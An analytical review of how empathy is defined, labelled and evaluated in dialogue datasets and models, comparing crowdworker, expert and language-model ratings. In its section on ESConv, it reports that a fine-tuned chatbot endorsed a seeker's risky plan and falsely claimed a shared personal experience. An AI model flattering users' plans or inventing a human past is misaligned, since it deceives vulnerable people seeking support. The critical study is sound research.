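Lahnala and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had treated emotion recognition as a substitute for empathy. They distinguish emotional empathy, a feeling in response to someone else's state, from cognitive empathy, the effort to understand how things look to that person, mainly through perspective-taking. In their view, research on language technology has concentrated on emotional empathy and neglected cognitive empathy.

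A review of 48 papers on empathy in language technology found that eight didn't describe empathy at all, ten described it vaguely, and ten left readers to infer its meaning from the task. Nineteen papers measured empathy with a single label or rating that covered only its emotional side. Eleven measured both the emotional and cognitive sides, eight of them with more than one question. Most of the papers came from one computational linguistics archive, so they may not represent research in other fields.

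One theory they describe breaks a person's view of a situation into six judgments: how pleasant it is, how much effort it will take, how much control they have, who is responsible, how much attention it demands and how certain the outcome is. "That sounds exhausting" shows that the supporter has noticed the effort. But the seeker also seems to believe that they can control the friend's drinking by withdrawing, and perhaps that they are responsible for it. A supporter could name every emotion correctly and still misunderstand the problem by missing those beliefs.

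Psychologists can test this kind of understanding by asking an observer what another person was thinking and feeling, and comparing the answer with the person's own account. Lahnala and colleagues knew of no research on language technology that had used this method. In EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv, speakers and seekers privately recorded an emotion and a description of the situation before the chat, so the researchers could have asked the other worker to guess both. ESConv's closing survey came closest to this test, but it measured whether seekers felt understood, and a warm supporter can give that impression without understanding much.

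Rashkin and colleagues' own experiments give some support to the criticism. They added a predicted emotion word to the start of each message, so that "I finally got promoted!" became "proud I finally got promoted!" In one set of models, this raised the empathy rating from 3.71 to 3.93, but adding a topic label from a classifier trained on online newsgroups raised it to 4.03. In the two other sets of models, the emotion word lowered the rating. If recognising the emotion were most of what empathy required, the emotion word should have helped more than the topic.

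The criticism applies better to how researchers measured empathy than to what the workers wrote. Questions were the listeners' most common type of response in Welivita and Pu's sample, and a question can be an attempt to understand someone's point of view. Lahnala and colleagues themselves cite a finding that listeners often respond to sadness and anger with questions instead of expressing a similar emotion.

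### Different labels on the same conversations

In 2025, Lahnala and colleagues tested whether the definition of empathy behind a dataset makes a practical difference. They took 18 labelling tasks from nine English datasets, including EmpatheticDialogues but not ESConv. For each of the 306 ordered pairs of tasks, they trained a language model on the first task and then the second, and compared it with a model trained only on the second. If two datasets capture the same thing, training on one should help with the other.

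The tasks rarely produced significant improvements and much more often caused significant harm. Those that helped most often and did the least harm had labels that directly named parts of empathy, such as the purpose of a reply.

Two of the researchers also rated each task from 1 to 5 for how detailed its definition of empathy was and how closely its labels matched that definition. Guessing the emotion word in EmpatheticDialogues averaged 2 for detail and 1 for match. Welivita and Pu's task, labeling the purpose of listeners' sentences in the same dataset, averaged 4.5 and 5.

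Differences in these ratings between the two tasks best predicted how much the first task would change performance on the second. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict that change, then shuffled one piece of information at a time to see how much the model's *R*² (the share of variation it explains) would fall. It fell by 0.40 when they shuffled the ratings for detail, by 0.29 when they shuffled the ratings for match, and by only 0.001 when they shuffled the similarity of the two datasets' texts.

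The individual results show what each kind of label contributed. F1 measures classification accuracy and *r* measures correlation; for both, 1 is perfect. The first three rows use the three ways of conveying empathy from the 2020 study of replies to distressed posts.

| What the model had to predict | No earlier task | After emotion words | After reply purposes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emotional reactions (F1) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
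| Interpretations (F1) | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Explorations (F1) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Empathy in condolences (*r*) | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Emotion in essays about the news (F1) | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Distress in essays about the news (*r*) | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Learning the emotion words first helped the model predict emotion and distress. It hurt the model's performance most on explorations and condolences, and the condolence raters had learned to consider the six judgments described above. This is what one would expect if emotion labels teach a model little about perspective-taking.

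The evidence is suggestive at best. There were only about 1,000 condolences, and training first on a dataset with a very detailed definition of empathy also lowered that correlation, to 0.31. The score for emotion in news essays ranged from 0.40 to 0.87 depending on the earlier task, so some of these differences may be noise. The models were also only used to recognise empathy in text written by people, and a dataset poor for that purpose could still contain useful examples of supportive replies.

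### When feeling better is the wrong goal

ESConv's main measure treats any fall in a painful emotion as an improvement. In *Computer says "No"* (2022), philosopher Alba Curry and computer scientist Amanda Cercas Curry reject that assumption. They argue that painful emotions help people recognize what they value and move them to act. Grief can show someone how much they cared about what they lost. If a boss denies someone a deserved promotion because of their gender, anger may lead a colleague to complain. A chatbot that soothes that anger may weaken the colleague's motive to complain while the injustice remains.

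They also point out that pleasant emotions can be mistaken, as when someone is proud of a nephew's maths result without knowing that he cheated. Whether to calm or encourage a feeling also depends on the person. A good friend might encourage anger in someone who rarely stands up for themselves, and temper the pride of someone prone to arrogance even when it is justified.

In the conversation about the drinking friend, the seeker's exhaustion was a sign that the arrangement couldn't continue. Earlier in the chat, the model had responded to that exhaustion with "I think you can get through this!" If the encouragement had worked, the seeker might have gone back to the shop the next day.

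Curry and Cercas Curry conclude that conversational AI shouldn't regulate emotions, although they allow that validation may help in psychotherapy or education. This goes further than their examples justify. The examples show that someone has to judge whether relief is appropriate, but it often is, and people may need to calm down before they can act sensibly on their anger. The conclusion also assumes that AI systems can't understand emotions, which doesn't apply to human supporters. Even so, a crowdworker who has known a stranger for 20 minutes can't judge their character as a friend would.

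Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, object to preference comparisons because workers choose what seems best at that moment, while the value of personal advice may only appear weeks later. Good support can involve saying no or disagreeing, as when a parent refuses a child candy or a therapist questions a client's story. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues would rather measure later outcomes, such as regret or progress towards a goal. In the drinking case, a researcher could ask after a month whether the seeker had kept away, whether they regretted it, and whether the friend had found help.

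They also distinguish empathic support from endorsement. A supporter can say that anyone in the seeker's position would be worn out and still not call the seeker's plan a great idea. Anderson and colleagues expect training on short-term preferences to blur this distinction, though workers' choices in HH-RLHF only slightly favored agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims. They also warn that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist, so an assistant that disagrees should explain why and let the user overrule it.

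### In defence of peer support

Some of these criticisms hold the datasets to the standards of counselling, which neither collection was meant to reproduce. Liu and colleagues write that some kinds of support may be "inappropriate, unrealistic, and too risky" for a dialogue system. Informal help has its own norms, which allow more than counselling does, and a friend who sincerely says "I've been there" is acting within them. *Helping relationships* describes a form of helping that includes listening, exploring problems, giving advice and providing direct assistance, in which helpers can use some of a counsellor's skills without "taking on the persona of counsellor".

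Research on training also supports ESConv's omission of the harder techniques. Hill and colleagues, who ran three studies on teaching insight skills, found "minimal evidence" in earlier research that such teaching works. The evidence for teaching basic skills was considerable, though methodologically limited. They say insight skills are hard to teach because helpers first need some mastery of exploration and a knowledge of theory. A short tutorial had little chance of teaching people to challenge others well, since instructors can't be confident that even a proper course does.

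This defence doesn't extend to danger and referral, because asking whether anyone is at risk, or suggesting a doctor, takes much less skill than interpreting someone's behaviour. ESConv's supporters could mention a service under the Information strategy, but none of the eight strategies was specifically for checking whether people were safe.

Seekers are the best judges of whether they felt heard. Lahnala and colleagues consider people's own accounts of their mental states more accurate than outside annotators' judgments, which is a good reason to prefer ESConv's seeker ratings to the outside ratings in EmpatheticDialogues. But the seeker with the drinking friend could accurately report feeling better without knowing that suddenly stopping drinking might put him in hospital.

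## How crowdworkers' judgments of empathy compare with experts'

Seekers can report whether they felt heard, but researchers often rely on ratings from people outside the conversation, usually crowdworkers. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, tested how closely crowdworkers agree with experts. They compared how three experts, crowdworkers and three language models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated the same 200 conversations. The study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in February 2026, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026).

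The experts were three of the paper's authors. Two are senior communication professors, one of whom has led hundreds of workshops on empathic communication. The third is a junior scholar who trained with that professor, which may have made their ratings more similar. All three specialize in communication and none is a clinician, so their ratings measure how well a reply follows research on empathic conversation, not whether it would be safe or effective as treatment.

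### 200 conversations and 21 questions

The researchers took 50 conversations from each of four datasets and used each dataset's own questions. They used only the EmpatheticDialogues conversations about negative emotions, with the three questions on empathy, relevance and fluency. EPITOME contains replies to distressed posts on Reddit. In Perceived Empathy, people recorded a description of a complicated personal situation and strangers replied in writing. In Lend an Ear, which the researchers created, people spent four minutes comforting a language model that played someone with trouble at work.

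Each expert gave 1,050 ratings across the 21 questions. The researchers compared the median of the three experts' ratings with the workers' ratings (averaged where there were several) and with the models' ratings. They measured agreement using quadratically weighted kappa. The table shows the results for Gemini, the model they used in the main analysis. The first column of figures shows the median kappa for the three pairs of experts.

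| Question | Expert and expert | Workers and experts | Model and experts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **EmpatheticDialogues** | | | |
| Understanding of feelings | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| **EPITOME** | | | |
| Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| **Perceived Empathy** | | | |
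| Would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for, seen (six questions) | 0.55–0.65 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.45–0.63 |
| Emotional support | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Effort | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| **Lend an Ear** | | | |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
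| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Focus on oneself | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the model and the experts, and 0.33 between the workers and the experts. Kumar and colleagues give 0.33 for the workers in their results but 0.20 in their discussion, apparently for the same comparison. The median of the 21 individual values is 0.33, and the only value equal to 0.20 is for whether the recipient would feel understood, so the figure in the discussion is probably a mistake or left over from an earlier draft.

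The experts agreed most on features visible in the text, such as questions and advice. They agreed less on whether a supporter had shown understanding, which requires more interpretation. The model's agreement scores (kappas) tended to be high or low on the same annotation questions as the experts' (a correlation of 0.67), while the workers' scores were largely unrelated to the experts' (0.17).

The comparison favours the model in two ways. The model's instructions included the researchers' guide to empathic communication and three examples from each dataset with the experts' scores. The workers never saw the experts' scores. The median of three experts' scores is also steadier than any single expert's, so it is easier to agree with. The figure of 0.60 is therefore not evidence that the model judges empathy better than an expert.

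Neither the crowdworkers nor the models agreed well with the experts on which replies were dismissive. The workers' kappa with the experts was 0.12, and none of the three models did better than 0.17. Replacing the workers with the models of early 2025 would therefore hardly have improved the detection of dismissive replies, which are the ones most likely to hurt someone who has just described a problem.

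The low figure for empathy in EmpatheticDialogues, 0.15, needs particular caution. Kumar and colleagues say two independent annotators rated each conversation, but the ratings probably come from the dataset's "selfeval" field, which has two sets of three scores and may record the speaker's and listener's own opinions. If so, the figure compares experts' ratings with those of the people in the conversation. Either way, the crowd scores are a very poor guide to which conversations experts would consider empathetic.

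### Generous readings

The workers' average rating was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. Three questions are about faults (giving unsolicited advice, focusing on oneself and dismissing emotions), so a higher rating on them is harsher. The workers were therefore more generous on at least 15 of the 18 questions about good qualities. Kumar and colleagues call this empathy inflation and suggest that workers give supporters credit for meaning well, while experts judge the effect of the words.

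In one Lend an Ear conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the other person's trouble as something everyone experiences. Four workers each interpreted it differently, as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding and dismissing emotions. Across the whole conversation, the experts found that the supporter neither encouraged elaboration nor demonstrated understanding, while the workers rated these at 2 and 3 out of 5.

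The sentence doesn't ask anything, so it is hard to see how it encourages anyone to elaborate. But "we all" can express solidarity, and the researchers' guide for the models recommends a reply that includes "We all need help sometimes." That reply, however, first tells the person that their hesitation is understandable. If someone told the exhausted mother, "We all shout at our kids," the experts would probably object for the same reason. "Anyone would be short-tempered after three weeks of it" also compares her with other people, but it refers to what she has been through.

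Such disagreements were common. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations with a reply that the experts found dismissive, at least one worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in this way. Individual workers misread replies less often than the percentage suggests, because each conversation had between two and 11 workers and one unusual reading was enough to count. If each of three workers, the median number, had a one-in-five chance of misreading the reply, the figure would be 49%. Most workers may have noticed the problem, or at least not mistaken it for support.

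People rate their own replies even more generously. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people from Prolific comforted language models that played someone with a personal or work problem. Afterwards, 87% said they had shown "quite a bit" or "very much" that they understood, but a language model's scores for the conversations agreed in only 9% of cases. For encouraging the other person to say more, the figures were 74% and 18%. The self-ratings also barely distinguished better supporters from worse ones. The scoring model can make mistakes, but in the earlier study models came close to the experts on both qualities.

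### What an hour of training achieved

EPITOME is the best test of whether training helps, because its workers had much more preparation than most. Its three-part scheme, from *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, draws on scales for face-to-face therapy, which the researchers adapted with clinical psychologists. These are its examples of weak and strong empathy for someone who writes, "I am about to have an anxiety attack":

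| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction: expresses warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation: shows an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration: asks about feelings or experiences the person hasn't described | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

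A reply that only gives advice, such as "Try talking to friends", counts as showing none of the three, however useful the advice is.

The eight Upwork workers first practised on ten examples with automatic feedback. They then had a phone call of up to an hour and labelled 20 posts, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers dropped two workers at this stage and later spot-checked the others at least twice. Agreement among the workers averaged a kappa of 0.69.

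Kumar and colleagues argue that this training didn't close the gap with experts. They point to explorations, which are easy to recognise, where the workers' kappa with the experts was 0.51, compared with 0.76 between experts. But the other two questions don't support the argument, because the workers' kappa with the experts was higher than that of a typical pair of experts, at 0.70 against 0.53 for emotional reactions and 0.37 against 0.29 for interpretations. Some of that advantage comes from comparing the workers with the experts' median rating, which is steadier than a single expert's. Even so, the workers averaged 0.53 over EPITOME's three questions, compared with 0.23 for those on Perceived Empathy and 0.29 for those on Lend an Ear. The scales and conversations differ, so training may not explain the higher agreement, but these results look more like partial success than failure.

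The training may also have caused some of the remaining disagreement. The workers found strong interpretation in 50% of the conversations, and the experts in only 20%. In one conversation, a supporter told a lonely person, "Being alone is difficult," and added, "I reconnected with an old friend." The experts rated the interpretation weak based on the first remark, while the worker rated it strong based on the second. EPITOME's rules count a description of a similar experience as strong interpretation, so the worker was probably applying the rule as taught. The experts had only a brief overview of the scheme and seem to have relied on their own standard, in which talking about oneself isn't a direct response to the other person's feelings.

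In the same reply, the supporter asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The worker considered this a strong exploration, but the experts considered it weak because it was superficial and left the seeker to find support elsewhere. Their judgment here is closer to EPITOME's rules, which reserve the strong grade for questions that name a specific feeling or experience. The worker evidently hadn't learned this distinction from an hour of training.

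A different kind of training can change what people write. In the experiment where participants comforted language models, an AI coach gave some of them written feedback after each of their first two conversations. Their later replies contained more validation and questions and less unsolicited advice. About 22% of them improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 3% of those without coaching. However, a language model scored the replies on the same six qualities the coach taught, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write what scores well. The experiment also didn't test whether participants became better at judging other people's replies.

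### Why averaging has limits

Researchers often ask several workers the same question and average the answers. This reduces random error but not a tendency that the workers share. Suppose workers rate a quality *b* points higher than the experts on average, and their individual ratings also vary randomly with a standard deviation of *σ*. The expected squared difference between the average of *n* workers and the experts is

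$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose crowdworkers rate empathy one point higher than experts on average (*b*), and their individual ratings vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of one point (*σ*). The expected squared difference between the crowdworkers' mean rating and the experts' rating is then 2 for a single worker, 1.33 for three and 1.09 for eleven. It never falls below 1, because averaging more ratings doesn't remove the workers' shared tendency to rate too high.

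Kumar and colleagues found that the workers' average agreed less well with the experts than the experts did with one another, and they conclude that averaging doesn't solve the problem. But they had a median of only three workers per conversation in Lend an Ear, and averaging over more might have helped a little. Subtracting the workers' usual generosity before comparing the ratings would also show how much of the gap comes from using the scale differently and how much from disagreement about which replies are better.

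### When the recipients disagree with the experts

In Perceived Empathy, the people who received the replies also rated them, answering six questions on whether the reply made them feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The untrained crowdworkers agreed with these recipients more than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11.

Kumar and colleagues doubt that the workers understood the recipients better. The recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, perhaps because criticising someone who has tried to help seems rude. The researchers argue that if workers inflate their ratings for the same reason, the two groups' ratings will look similar without reflecting any shared judgment.

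The mathematics of kappa supports only half of this explanation. With quadratic weights, kappa can be written as

$$\kappa_w=\frac{2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}$$

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the two groups' average ratings, *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ their standard deviations, and *ρ* the correlation between them. If the correlation is zero, kappa is also zero, even if both groups give almost everyone a 6. Shared generosity therefore can't produce a kappa of 0.33 without some agreement about which replies were better.

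Inflation in the recipients' ratings could still explain why the experts agreed with them less than the workers did. Suppose the workers' and the experts' ratings both had a correlation of 0.33 with the recipients', and all three groups' ratings were equally spread out. The workers' kappa would be 0.33 if their average matched the recipients', but the experts' would be only 0.11 if their average were two standard deviations lower. Two standard deviations is a large difference, but it is possible when recipients use only the top of the scale. The experts would then be stricter than the workers but no worse at recognising which replies had helped people feel heard.

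The other explanation is that the experts were measuring something different from what the recipients were. The experts know the research on what usually makes people feel heard, while each recipient was reporting one experience. The exhausted mother might feel cared for when a stranger writes, "You're a good mum. Try to get an early night." The experts might mark the same reply down for offering advice before acknowledging her feelings. The researchers' guide for the models criticises "Have you reached out to a therapist?" as a response to someone who is overwhelmed and hasn't asked for solutions, but a clinician worried about that person might think it was the most important question in the conversation.

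The existing data can't show which explanation is right. All six results come from the same 50 conversations, and the questions overlap so much that the results amount to little more than one comparison. With so few conversations, either kappa could easily be off by 0.1 or more.

Other evidence suggests that crowdworkers aren't reliable guides to the recipient's view either. In *Empathic Conversations* (Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues, 2022), 75 Mechanical Turk workers held 500 conversations in pairs about distressing news stories. Each participant rated their partner's empathy from 1 to 7 at the end, and three outside workers rated the empathy in every message. The correlation between the outside workers' ratings and the partners' was only 0.13. The outside workers also disagreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 (a measure similar to kappa that works for more than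 two raters). The participants were discussing other people's misfortunes rather than seeking help, and a single score for a whole conversation may not match ratings of individual messages. But the correlation would probably be higher if workers shared a strong intuition about how empathy feels to the person receiving it.

Omitaomu and colleagues also show how much a published agreement figure can depend on the calculation. By filtering out deviant ratings and calculating alpha differently, they could raise it above 0.7 for every quality they measured. They call this "alpha hacking" and report the lower figures instead.

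Psychotherapy research gives some reason to take both recipients' and outside observers' ratings of empathy seriously. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) combined 59 samples totaling 3,599 clients and found a correlation of 0.31 between therapists' empathy and the outcome of therapy. Clients' and observers' ratings of empathy both predicted the outcome better than the therapists' own ratings did. The clients were seeing trained therapists, so the result may not hold for a few messages from a stranger. But it suggests that an observer can notice something that matters to a client's progress, even if the client would describe it differently.

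### Large differences and small ones

Communication researchers have long studied a related quality called verbal person-centredness, which is how far a message acknowledges another person's feelings and helps them explore them. To use invented examples, "You're making too much of this" would rank near the bottom of the scale. "That's hard, but he'll be home soon" would be somewhere in the middle, because it offers sympathy and then moves on. "Three weeks of hospital visits and then the kids. What was going through your mind tonight?" would rank higher. Trained raters can apply the scale quite consistently. Kumar and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.73 for 15-minute conversations. They also cite research in which most people asked to write a comforting message produced something near the middle of the scale, and suggest that people who don't write highly empathetic messages may not recognise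 them either.

Ordinary people seem to appreciate person-centred messages. High and Dillard's 2012 meta-analysis of 23 studies found that more person-centred messages were more effective at helping people. Person-centredness was even more strongly linked to how effective people thought the messages were. Lay judgments therefore tend to agree with the theory about which messages are better, but they are a better guide to what looks supportive than to what helps. The link was weaker in studies where the supporter was a confederate, someone secretly working with the researchers.

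The later experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests that crowdworkers agree with a language model's empathy scores more often when the scores are further apart. They asked 150 people on Prolific to read pairs of conversations about the same problem and choose the more empathetic one. The model had already scored each conversation on a scale from −12 to 12 by adding its ratings for three good qualities and subtracting its ratings for three faults. People chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time when the scores differed by one point, 73% when they differed by five, and 93% when they differed by ten. A ranking based on all their choices correlated at 0.85 with the model's own ranking from pairwise comparisons.

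This agreement is much better than you would expect from the kappa of 0.33, partly because workers were comparing two conversations. A worker who is generous to every supporter favors both conversations equally, so this cancels out. Combining many people's choices also removes much of the random error. The researchers also selected conversations from every part of the model's ranking, and very different conversations are easier to put in order than similar ones. The standard was a language model's score, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well people would have agreed with experts.

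People were much less reliable at detecting moderate improvements. The AI coach raised participants' scores by 2.9 points on average, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer the improved conversation about two-thirds of the time. But their own statistical model gives about 58%, not far above chance.

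## What dialogue models learn by imitating crowdworkers

Crowdworkers wrote the conversations in EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv, and other crowdworkers judged the first models trained on them. In both cases, the judges clearly preferred the trained model to one trained without those conversations. The models had only about 85 to 90 million parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. But they make the effect of imitation unusually easy to see, because the researchers knew exactly what data they had added.

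### From Reddit to "Oh no!"

Rashkin and colleagues began with a model trained to predict replies in 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. They fine-tuned it on the listeners' replies in EmpatheticDialogues, giving it up to four previous messages but not the emotion word or the speaker's description. Fine-tuning on about 22,300 examples took an hour on one graphics processor, compared with two days on 32 processors for the Reddit training.

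After this hour, the typical probability that the model gave to each token of a real listener's reply had risen from about 3.6% to 4.7%. That is a modest change, but it made a large difference to the crowdworkers who rated the replies from 1 to 5:

| Source of the replies | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small model, Reddit only | 2.31 | 2.21 | 3.89 |
| Small model, fine-tuned | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
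| Slightly larger model, Reddit only | 2.84 | 2.97 | 4.01 |
| Slightly larger model, fine-tuned | 3.61 | 3.62 | 4.46 |
| Human listeners | 4.19 | 4.55 | 4.68 |

Fine-tuning closed half of the gap in empathy ratings between the small model and the human listeners. Its relevance ratings rose even more, so raters may have found the model more empathetic partly because it had started to talk about the right subject.

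One test message was about someone who had come to the speaker's door with a gun. The Reddit model's reply was "I'm not sure if you're joking or not." The fine-tuned model's reply was "Oh no! What did you do?" The second reply is much better, and it follows one of the listeners' most common patterns, an exclamation followed by a question.

Rashkin and colleagues also tested models that select an existing reply instead of writing one, which helps to separate what a model has learned from the replies available to it. Fine-tuning raised such a model's empathy score from 3.45 to 3.76 when it chose from the listeners' replies, but lowered it from 2.82 to 2.51 when it chose from Reddit comments. The model seems to have learned to recognise the listeners' style, which was useful only when replies in that style were available. If it had learned to recognise empathetic replies in general, it should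 have found better ones among a million Reddit comments.

A reply could still fit badly. When a parent wrote that their son had failed his exams and that they didn't know what to do, a larger fine-tuned selection model chose "Oh no! Did he not study?", which a listener had written to somebody else.

### A tag first, then the words

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of BlenderBot, a chatbot that already had some training in empathetic responding. They split the ESConv conversations into training examples, each containing one supporter message and the four messages before it. The conversations average almost 30 messages, so no training example linked advice near the end to something the seeker had said at the start.

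One version learned only the supporters' words. The main version learned to predict the strategy tag and then the words. For a conversation so far *x*, a tag *s* and a reply *y* of *T* tokens, the probability is

$$p(s,y\mid x)=p(s\mid x)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,s,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

When someone chats with this version, the program picks a tag at random according to the first probability, and the model writes a reply that suits the tag.

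Participants from Mechanical Turk talked to two models in random order about a problem and said which was better in five respects. Each comparison covered 100 trials. The table gives wins and losses for the version with tags, and the remaining trials were ties.

| Which model was better? | Against untuned BlenderBot | Against tuning without tags | Against random tags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fluency | 71–24 | 52–35 | 53–35 |
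| Identifying the problem | 65–25 | 50–34 | 54–37 |
| Comforting | 75–20 | 54–34 | 47–39 |
| Suggestions | 72–21 | 47–39 | 48–27 |
| Overall | 73–20 | 51–34 | 56–36 |

Most of the improvement probably came from the conversations rather than the tags. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the untuned model with the version tuned without tags, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives an estimate. Leaving out ties, the version with tags won 78% of its trials against the untuned model and 60% against the version without tags. If the formula holds, the version without tags would beat the untuned model about 71% of the time, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total gain on the formula's scale.

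Participants strongly preferred the tuned model on fluency, almost as much as on comforting, even though the supporters' tutorial didn't teach fluency. Either the untuned model was hard to follow, or a good overall impression of the tuned model influenced every answer. The second possibility is a reason for caution about treating the questions as separate measures.

Over 300 conversations, the model's use of strategies closely followed the workers' pattern, with questions early on and more suggestions later. Liu and colleagues had trained the model to match the workers' probabilities and then drawn tags from those probabilities, so the close match mainly confirms that the training worked. They call it "important evidence" that models choose strategies as human supporters do. The comparison with a version that used random tags is better evidence. That version used each strategy as often as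 the workers did overall, but regardless of the conversation, and participants liked it less. They noticed the difference most in the suggestions, which help little before the supporter knows what is wrong.

### How the model came to endorse a plan

The conversation about the friend who drinks shows how the tags can affect a reply. The model's first two messages were tagged Question, and the second asked where the friend drank. When the seeker mentioned being exhausted, the program drew the tag Reflection of Feelings, and the model named the exhaustion before adding some encouragement.

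When the seeker suggested breaking off contact, the program drew the tag Affirmation and Reassurance, and the model replied, "I think it's a great idea!" The next tag, Self-disclosure, led the model to claim that it had been in the same situation.

The Affirmation tag was meant for messages that affirm the seeker's strengths, not their plans. But it applies to a whole message and doesn't distinguish praise for a person from agreement with a decision. A model learns only that encouraging words tend to follow the tag. "You will" and "through this" are among the most typical phrases. When a seeker has just proposed a plan, the plan is the most obvious thing to encourage.

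The random draw can therefore largely decide the answer before the model has written a word. Suppose the model gives Affirmation a probability of 40%, and Question and Providing Suggestions 30% each. Suppose also that it would endorse the plan in 90% of affirmations, 10% of questions and 30% of suggestions. (These figures are invented.) The chance of an endorsement is

$$0.4\times0.9+0.3\times0.1+0.3\times0.3=0.48$$

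before the draw, and 0.9 once the program has drawn Affirmation. With a different tag, the same model might have asked what the seeker hoped the silence would achieve.

ESConv's supporters were describing their own past when they used self-disclosure, so a worker who wrote "I was in the same situation" may have been telling the truth. The model learns that such a sentence is likely after the self-disclosure tag, but its training does not depend on whether the sentence is true.

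However, BlenderBot's replies already included claims to a human life before it was fine-tuned on ESConv. Liu and colleagues also print a conversation about the same problem with the untuned model, whose replies were far more about itself, including claims that it was looking for the right person and couldn't get used to living in the city. The seeker eventually asked, "I thought you are here to help me?" Fine-tuning seems to have replaced this rambling with a brief, sympathetic claim that is just as false but much easier to believe.

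The researchers chose these single conversations to illustrate their results, and they don't print one with the version tuned without tags. That version might also have endorsed the plan if workers often agreed with seekers' plans.

### Judges who share the workers' standard

Three of the five questions that participants answered (on identifying the problem, comforting and suggestions) correspond to the three stages in the supporters' tutorial. The participants came from Mechanical Turk and used the same chat platform as the workers who had written ESConv. The test could therefore establish that the model had learned the skills the dataset was meant to teach, but not that these were the right skills. For example, if the workers and participants both think a supporter should back a seeker's decision, the participants will prefer a model that does so.

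EmpatheticDialogues has the same weakness. US workers on Mechanical Turk wrote the replies and rated the models, though Rashkin and colleagues don't say whether anyone did both.

These judgments are still useful because the ESConv participants had brought their own problems to the models and knew which one had comforted them. But Liu and colleagues go further when they write that users' preference for the tuned models "proves the high-quality and utility of ESConv". The preference is good evidence that ESConv is useful for training models to comfort people, but establishing its quality would also require judges with a different standard, such as counsellors.

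Automatic measures are even more circular. BLEU and ROUGE-L, two of the most common, count how many words or phrases a model's reply shares with the reply the worker wrote. A better reply in different words gets a low score. For example, in Liu and colleagues' results, people preferred the version with tags, although it scored slightly lower on BLEU than the version without them (5.35 against 5.45).

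Later researchers kept both methods. Lee and colleagues' review of systems before and after ChatGPT covers eight studies that used ESConv, published from 2021 to 2023. All eight used BLEU, and five had people judge the same four qualities: fluency, identification, comforting and suggestions. One study instead asked three experts in linguistics or psychology to rate the replies. Where researchers used only the usual measures, a new system could score higher than earlier ones and still have every fault that the workers and judges shared.

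### Repetition that raters couldn't see

Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, found a fault that this kind of evaluation had missed. They surveyed 21 systems, 13 of them trained on EmpatheticDialogues, and tested the nine of those with public code, including Rashkin and colleagues' original. Each system generated a reply at each of the 5,255 points in the test conversations where a human listener had replied.

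The listeners wrote 5,201 different replies. The original system produced 2,614 different replies, and a 2021 system called CEM produced 795, using each one between six and seven times on average. Most of the systems used fewer than 40 different words to begin their replies, while the listeners used 407.

A rater who sees one reply from each conversation can't notice that a model keeps repeating itself. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues imagine a program that answers every happy message with "I'm happy to hear that" and every sad one with "I'm sorry to hear that". They argue that raters would find each reply empathetic, relevant and fluent.

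A model that imitates people can use their stock phrases much more often than they did in the data. Suppose that ten out of 100 listeners respond to sad news with "I'm sorry to hear that" and the other 90 each write something different. The best-fitting model gives the stock phrase a probability of 10% and each other reply 1%, so a program that always picks the most probable reply will use the stock phrase every time. Rashkin and colleagues' generative model searched for high-probability replies, whereas Liu and colleagues' drew words partly at random, which produces more variety. Repetition isn't inevitable, since two of the nine systems produced more than 4,700 different replies.

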